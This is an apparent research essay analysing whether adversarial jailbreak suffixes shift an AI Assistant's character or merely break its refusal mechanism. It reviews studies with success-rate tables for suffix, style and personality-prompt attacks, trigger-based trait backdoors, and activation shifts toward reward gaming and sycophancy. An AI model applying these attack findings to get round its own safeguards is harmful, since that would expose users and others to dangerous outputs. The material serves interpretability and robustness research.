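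The forum commenter who asked for predictions made in advance had a similar complaint. In the exchange about insecure code, a respondent, apparently one of the post's authors, disputed that the training examples looked like ordinary carelessness. The respondent estimated that about a sixth of them inserted a command giving everyone full access to a file, though the user hadn't asked for it. The respondent also cited a result whose opposite would be harder to explain. Models fine-tuned to use archaic names for birds began to answer as if it were the 19th century, with claims such as that the United States has 38 states. The commenter conceded that this result was harder to explain either way.

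The reply admitted that if insecure code had not made models malicious, this wouldn't have been strong evidence against the theory. It also said that the actual result had persuaded many observers, including its writer. That may sound like having it both ways, but it is consistent if the result was surprising. For a theory $H$ and a possible result $E$, probability theory requires that

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

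Suppose someone gives the theory a probability of 0.5 and the result a probability of 0.3, and would raise the theory's probability to 0.8 on seeing the result. Under the equation, they must then lower it to about 0.37 if the result doesn't occur. An unexpected success can therefore raise the theory's probability much more than its absence would lower it, although the absence must lower it somewhat.

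Suffixes are a different case because the theory suggests what should happen. To apply it, we ask what the Assistant would do, and an Assistant that received a harmful request followed by gibberish would presumably refuse or ask what the user meant. In successful attacks it does neither, so the prediction fails, and Marks and colleagues add a bug to explain why. This is reasonable as long as the bug has testable consequences of its own.

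The problem might fade as models become more capable, since Marks and colleagues list limited capability as a source of these distortions. Suffixes found on open models mostly fail on recent commercial ones. But developers may have trained newer models to resist known suffixes, as Souly and colleagues suggest for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 70B, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from capability.

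If the model still represents an unwilling Assistant while it writes a willing one, measurements of the Assistant's traits should stay the same during an attack. If those measurements shifted towards eagerness or recklessness before the reply began, Marks and colleagues could still call the cause a bug, but they would have to give up the claim that the model doesn't represent the Assistant as more likely to comply.

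## Whether the Assistant's character shifts

The reader who disagreed with Marks and colleagues suggested two slightly different things. One is that the Assistant's personality evolves, which means it acquires a trait it lacked. The other is that the Assistant gives in to its desire to please, which means it stops resisting a desire it already had.

A lasting trait would show in almost everything the Assistant did. If the suffix made the model represent the Assistant as a flatterer, the Assistant would praise a bad poem as well as explain how to build a bomb, and it would probably keep flattering in later turns. With a momentary disposition, the Assistant is the same character as before, but its wish to please outweighs its reluctance in this exchange, as when a normally firm person gives in to a persistent salesman. Both are character shifts, because the model accurately writes an Assistant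 who is now willing. But the momentary kind is close to refusal bypass, and it is hard to say how they differ if only the Assistant's reluctance to do harm changes.

The suffix might instead change what the Assistant believes about the request, so that the same cautious character takes it for a puzzle to decode, a piece of fiction or a test. This wouldn't be a character shift, since people who misread a situation often act out of character without having changed. If the Assistant would have seen through the trick, the model is simulating it badly. But if the Assistant would have been fooled too, the simulation is accurate, and none of the four explanations quite covers that case.

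### Gibberish that a model can read

The argument for a character shift has three premises: that strings meaningless to a person can mean something to a model, that some of these strings can carry information about the Assistant's character, and that the search for a suffix finds strings that carry such information.

The idea that models can read such strings has a precedent in research on image classifiers. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues made tiny changes to pictures so that a classifier mistook, say, a dog for a cat. They then trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with the mistaken labels. To a person, this training set would look like dogs labelled as cats. Yet the new classifier did reasonably well on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures, which supports their theory that networks learn useful patterns people don't notice. They called these patterns features, meaning properties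 of the input that help prediction, not something in the activations.

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, looked for a counterpart in text. They took an ordinary sentence $S$, shuffled its words, inserted some exclamation marks, and ran a search similar to that of Zou and colleagues. The target was the original sentence instead of a compliant opening. They wanted the string $x$ from which several models could best recover $S$:

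$$S' = \arg\max_{x} \sum_{M} \sum_{t} \log P_M(S \mid x, t)$$

Here $M$ ranges over the models used in the search, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and $t$ over tasks such as translating the string into natural language. The resulting strings look much like adversarial suffixes, with stray brackets and scraps of code, but they still contain some of the original sentence's words.

Duan and colleagues then asked questions in plain English about the content of the strings. Some questions were about invented things, so that a model couldn't answer from memory, and others were easy school mathematics problems. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers from five models that weren't used in the search, including GPT-4o.

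| Questions about | Original text | Shuffled words with junk added | String found by the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented things | 98 | 54 | 80 |
| School mathematics | 88 | 27 | 54 |

The middle column shows that a model can answer many of the questions by picking out familiar words. But the search added about 26 points on each set of questions, even for models that weren't used in the search. Base models could read the strings too, so the ability doesn't depend on post-training. With eight worked examples in the prompt, base Llama-3-8B solved 42% of the mathematics problems from the searched strings and 87% from the original text.

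This is good evidence that gibberish can carry meaning for a model, and it weakens the assumption that a jumbled suffix gives the model no information about the Assistant. It doesn't show that any adversarial suffix does give such information. Duan and colleagues started from the words of a meaningful sentence and rewarded strings for preserving its meaning, whereas Zou and colleagues started from an arbitrary string and rewarded only the compliant opening. The reader's suggestion would look much stronger if several models were asked to translate working suffixes into plain English and agreed on something about an Assistant that wants to please.

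### Suffixes that carry a style

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unleashing the Unseen*, applied the same idea to suffixes. (A different Zhao led the 2025 study that separated harmfulness from refusal.) They conjectured that adversarial suffixes may represent meaningful features, and first searched for suffixes with a harmless purpose.

The researchers had Llama-2-7B-Chat answer 1,000 ordinary requests, once as poems and once in a structured, point-by-point format, and filtered out anything harmful. For each style, they then searched for a single suffix that would produce it whatever the request. The table shows the results of adding these suffixes to new requests. The style figures come from human judges.

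| Model | Style the suffix was optimised for | Harmless requests answered in that style (%) | Harmful requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Poem | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Points | 87 | 68 |
| Mistral-7B | Poem | 74 | 67 |
| Mistral-7B | Points | 89 | 88 |

Mistral-7B had weak safety training, so the Llama-2 results are more informative. A suffix that amounts to "answer in points" got Llama-2 to answer about two-thirds of the harmful requests, even though the search for it used no harmful examples. The single space that makes some models start a numbered list seems to work similarly. The poem suffix produced its style just as reliably but got none of the harmful requests answered, so a strong influence on style isn't enough by itself to get harmful requests answered.

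This shows that a suffix can both carry usable information and defeat refusal, which Zhao and colleagues take as support for their conjecture. But the information is about the layout of the reply, and an Assistant who answers in points isn't more eager to please than one who answers in paragraphs. Showing that a suffix carries information therefore doesn't establish that the Assistant's character has changed.

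The researchers also ran the experiment in reverse, searching for suffixes using 1,000 harmful requests paired with harmful answers and then attaching them to harmless requests. Some suffixes gave the model's replies a recognisable style. One made the model fill its replies with basic programming, and another made it repeat phrases and sentences. Others had no effect the researchers could identify.

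These effects look even less like changes of character. Repetitive replies would fit degraded simulation better, since a competent author wouldn't write the Assistant that way. However, the researchers identified the styles by reading the replies, and the clearest examples came from suffixes that no user could type, because they were numbers fed directly into the network.

### What shifts just before the reply

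A test of whether a suffix changes how the model represents the Assistant has to measure something closer to character than to layout. The story-based directions of Scherbakov and colleagues do this to some extent, since many of their 1,036 pairs of concepts describe how a person or an AI system behaves. For each pair, language models wrote 1,000 stories about each concept, in five languages and ten genres, and matched stories shared the same set-up. In one pair, one agent works earnestly towards a goal while the other exploits the reward system for credit. The direction for a pair, $v_k$, is the difference between the average activations on its two sets of stories.

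On their 520 harmful requests, they recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, with and without the suffix. They averaged over the requests and measured how far the suffix had moved the average towards the opposite of each concept:

$$\Delta c_k = \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{without}}, v_k) - \cos(\bar{h}_{\text{with}}, v_k)$$

The four largest shifts in each model were as follows.

| Model | The suffix moved activations towards | Shift |
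|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Generating child sexual abuse material | 0.20 |
| | Complying when the request is framed as hypothetical | 0.20 |
| | Fulfilling harmful requests written in cipher | 0.19 |
| | Helping with biological weapons | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Gaming a preference model | 0.15 |
| | Pursuing a proxy instead of the true objective | 0.15 |
| | Considering only the people in the conversation | 0.14 |
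| | Exclusive design | 0.14 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Disclosing secrets inside role-play | 0.15 |
| | Helping with biological weapons | 0.15 |
| | Treating all guidelines as equally flexible | 0.15 |
| | Yielding to gradual harmful framing | 0.14 |

These labels shouldn't be taken literally. The requests covered many kinds of harm, so the average shift can't mean that the model represented the concept of biological weapons each time.

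Scherbakov and colleagues checked the labels, though not on attacked models. For every direction, they found the highest-scoring texts in large samples of chats and web pages, and had another language model judge whether these expressed the concept. Every direction had at least one confirmed example in every model, and nearly all had 16 or more. Concepts related to attacks on safety, which fill much of the table, had some of the fewest confirmed examples. The researchers also steered models along the directions while the models answered neutral questions, and the replies usually expressed the intended concept and stayed fluent.

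They also tested whether the shifts matter to the attack. They chose the five directions that had moved most at a late layer and pushed the activations back towards the safe side, just before the reply. The table gives the average harmfulness of the replies, from 0 to 1, on the same 520 requests.

| Model | Suffix only | Pushed back along the five directions | Pushed in random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
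| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.101 | 0.091 | 0.103 |

So the directions have a causal effect on the attack, at least in Qwen and Llama. The same push hardly ever made the models refuse harmless requests (0.6% of the time for Qwen and never for the other two). The directions therefore don't seem to trigger refusal of every request, although a push at a single token might be too weak to do that. As with capping, reversing a shift doesn't prove that its label is right, because the push could add caution whatever the suffix had done.

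### What kind of change the shifts indicate

Qwen's ten largest shifts are all toward going along with something the model should resist. This could mean that the Assistant has become eager to comply, or that its character is unchanged and its refusal mechanism has failed. Measuring the shifts just before the reply makes it harder to tell which, because the 2025 study of harmfulness and refusal found that activations at that point mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse.

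The shift towards fulfilling requests in cipher fits a changed belief better than a changed character. The model may treat the message as something to decode and the decoding as its task. A related shift, from applying the rules to plain text towards complying with encoded requests, was among the ten largest in all three models on at least one of the two sets of requests. But jumbled text looks encoded, so a random string might cause the same shifts. Scherbakov and colleagues report no comparison with random suffixes. Arditi and colleagues made one for the refusal direction in one small model, and activation along that direction stayed high with random strings. The loss of refusal is therefore probably not a general effect of gibberish, but the apparent recognition of a cipher could be.

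Llama provides the best evidence for the reader's suggestion that the Assistant's character changes. Its largest shift was towards gaming a preference model, which is a model that predicts which replies people will like. Gaming it means getting high scores for replies that don't deserve them. Llama's eighth largest shift was towards sycophantic agreement under pressure from the user, and Gemma's tenth largest was towards softening prohibitions to keep rapport. All three shifts sound like a desire to please.

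But Llama's list also contains exclusive design and putting up barriers, which wouldn't please anyone in particular. A simpler reading is that the suffix moved the model along a direction that many of the concepts share. The 1,036 concept directions overlap a great deal. In each model, a single direction running roughly from good conduct to bad accounts for between 23% and 25% of their combined squared length. If the suffix moved the activations towards bad conduct in general, sycophancy would rise along with dozens of other faults, and the ranking would be weak evidence of which ones mattered.

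The size of the shifts doesn't correspond to how often the attack succeeds either. Gemma's largest shift was about as big as Llama's, but the suffixes succeeded on 10% of requests to Gemma and 38% of those to Llama. Cosines may not be comparable between models. If they are, a shift of this size isn't enough to make the Assistant comply.

### Measuring one trait at a time

Persona vectors (Chen et al., 2025) are a more direct way to look for a change of character. A model answers questions once when told to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and again when told to show its opposite. The vector is the difference between the average activations in each case, and how far new activations lie along it indicates how strongly the model is expressing the trait. A sycophancy vector could therefore detect that the Assistant has become sycophantic, a change the Assistant Axis might miss.

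In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used persona vectors to study jailbreaks. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on ordinary questions about subjects such as health, answered in the voice of an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating character. They then sent the models harmful requests worded to suit the character. The table gives the percentage of these requests that produced usable harmful instructions.

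| Model | Evil | Sycophantic | Hallucinating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, unmodified | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 76 | 56 | 72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, unmodified | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, fine-tuned | 81 | 45 | 81 |

In the Qwen model with the evil character, successful jailbreaks raised activations along the evil vector, while plain harmful requests that failed left them near their usual level. These jailbreaks seem to bring out a character who then complies.

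This does not show that suffixes do the same to an ordinary Assistant. The researchers had trained the trait into the model beforehand, and the same prompts almost never worked on the unmodified models. The prompts were also readable, unlike typical optimised suffixes. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the reply, so a reply full of harmful instructions might score as evil because of its content, regardless of which character is speaking. They describe this evidence as correlational. Showing that a suffix changes the character would require measuring the activations before the reply begins.

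Another of their experiments is closer to a suffix attack. They trained models on 500 examples in which a trigger, such as a rare word, came before the user's question and the answer showed the trait, and on 500 examples with no trigger and a normal answer. To measure the result, they had a judge model read each reply and give a probability $p_s$ to every score $s$ from 0 to 100, and took the average:

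$$\text{TES} = \frac{\sum_{s} s\, p_s}{\sum_{s} p_s}$$

The trigger sharply raised the score for the trait it had been trained with, but not for the other traits. Without the trigger, the scores stayed near normal. A short string unrelated to the question can therefore change an Assistant's character, and the change shows in answers to harmless questions. But training created the link between the trigger and the trait. An adversarial suffix could have the same effect only if it happened to activate a similar link.

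Su and colleagues also compared these models with ones trained by an earlier method to comply whenever a trigger appeared. Those models typically produced an opening such as "Sure, here is" and then nothing usable. Their empty replies probably come from how the earlier method trained them, because prefilling a compliant opening leads to useful replies with no change of character beforehand. For the same reason, the useful replies that successful suffixes produce don't by themselves favour character shift.

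### Personality and susceptibility

If an Assistant gives in because it wishes to please, one with an accommodating personality should be easier to attack. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* allows a rough check. The study gave seven open models system prompts describing each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism) and tried three attacks on 50 harmful requests. Each attack had been optimised against the model without a personality prompt and was reused unchanged. Only one of the three, LAA, searches for a suffix, which it combines with a readable template.

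Describing a conscientious person in the system prompt raised LAA's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58% of requests. No personality description made any model comply without an attack.

However, the results don't support the idea that an agreeable Assistant gives in more easily. Across the 21 combinations of model and attack, the agreeable prompt lowered the success rate in nine, raised it in six and left it unchanged in six. With Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the success rate of LAA from 90% to 52% and that of AutoDAN, another attack, from 54% to 2%. Agreeableness includes kindness as well as a desire to please, and a kind character might care more about the people a bomb would hurt. A prompt describing a sycophant would be a better test.

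No other trait had a consistent effect either. The conscientious prompt that greatly helped LAA against Llama-2-7B had no effect on AutoDAN's success rate against the same model. The study also tested ten rewordings of each personality prompt, written by a language model, on Llama-2-13B with LAA. The traits kept the same order, with openness the most vulnerable and agreeableness the least, so the meaning of the prompt seems to matter. The wording matters too, since the original agreeable prompt lowered the success rate from 14% to 6%, while its rewordings raised it to 18% on average.

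Personality may affect susceptibility to attack by changing how readily the model refuses. In Llama-2-13B, one direction in the activations separated successful attacks from failed ones. Across the six conditions, the average position of the activations along that direction correlated strongly with the success rate (0.94). Some personalities may leave the model closer to complying, so that a smaller change is enough for the attack to succeed. That would explain how character can affect susceptibility without the attack changing the character.

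### The spillover test

If a suffix gives the Assistant a new trait, the trait should also appear in its answers to harmless questions. A test could attach the suffix to such questions and measure how the Assistant behaves. To test the reader's suggestion, the questions should invite sycophancy. For example, a user might share a bad poem and hope for praise, or insist on a wrong answer to a sum. A judge could score the replies for flattery, as Su and colleagues did, and a persona vector for sycophancy could provide a second measurement before the reply begins.

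The test needs three comparisons besides a random string of the same length. A suffix from a failed search would show what optimisation does when it doesn't defeat refusal. In the second comparison, the experimenter would leave out the suffix and write "Sure" at the start of the Assistant's reply, because a suffix optimised for that word may make the Assistant agree with a wrong sum simply by making it open with agreement. Finally, a plain instruction to be a flatterer would show whether the questions can detect flattery.

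The three kinds of change predict different results.

| What the suffix changes | Harmless question with the suffix | Later question without it | Model's account of what the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting trait | More flattery | Still more flattery | Correct |
| A momentary disposition | Perhaps more flattery | Normal | Correct |
| A belief about the request | Normal, or an attempt to decode the string | Normal | A puzzle, a story or a test |

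Earlier studies have run parts of this test. Zhao and colleagues added jailbreaking suffixes to harmless requests, but recorded the style and format of the replies, not the Assistant's traits. Su and colleagues measured traits on harmless questions, but used a trigger they had trained into the model. Nikolić and colleagues used suffixes on harmless mathematics questions, which measures competence.

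If the suffix caused no more flattery than a random string, it would be hard to argue that it makes the Assistant lastingly more eager to please. It could still cause a momentary change, because the Assistant might give in only when a harmful request puts its wish to please in conflict with its caution. One could test this by asking in a single message for bomb-making instructions and a review of a bad poem. If the Assistant is giving in to a wish to please, it should provide the instructions and also praise the poem. If it has only lost its ability to refuse, it should provide them but review the poem as honestly as before.
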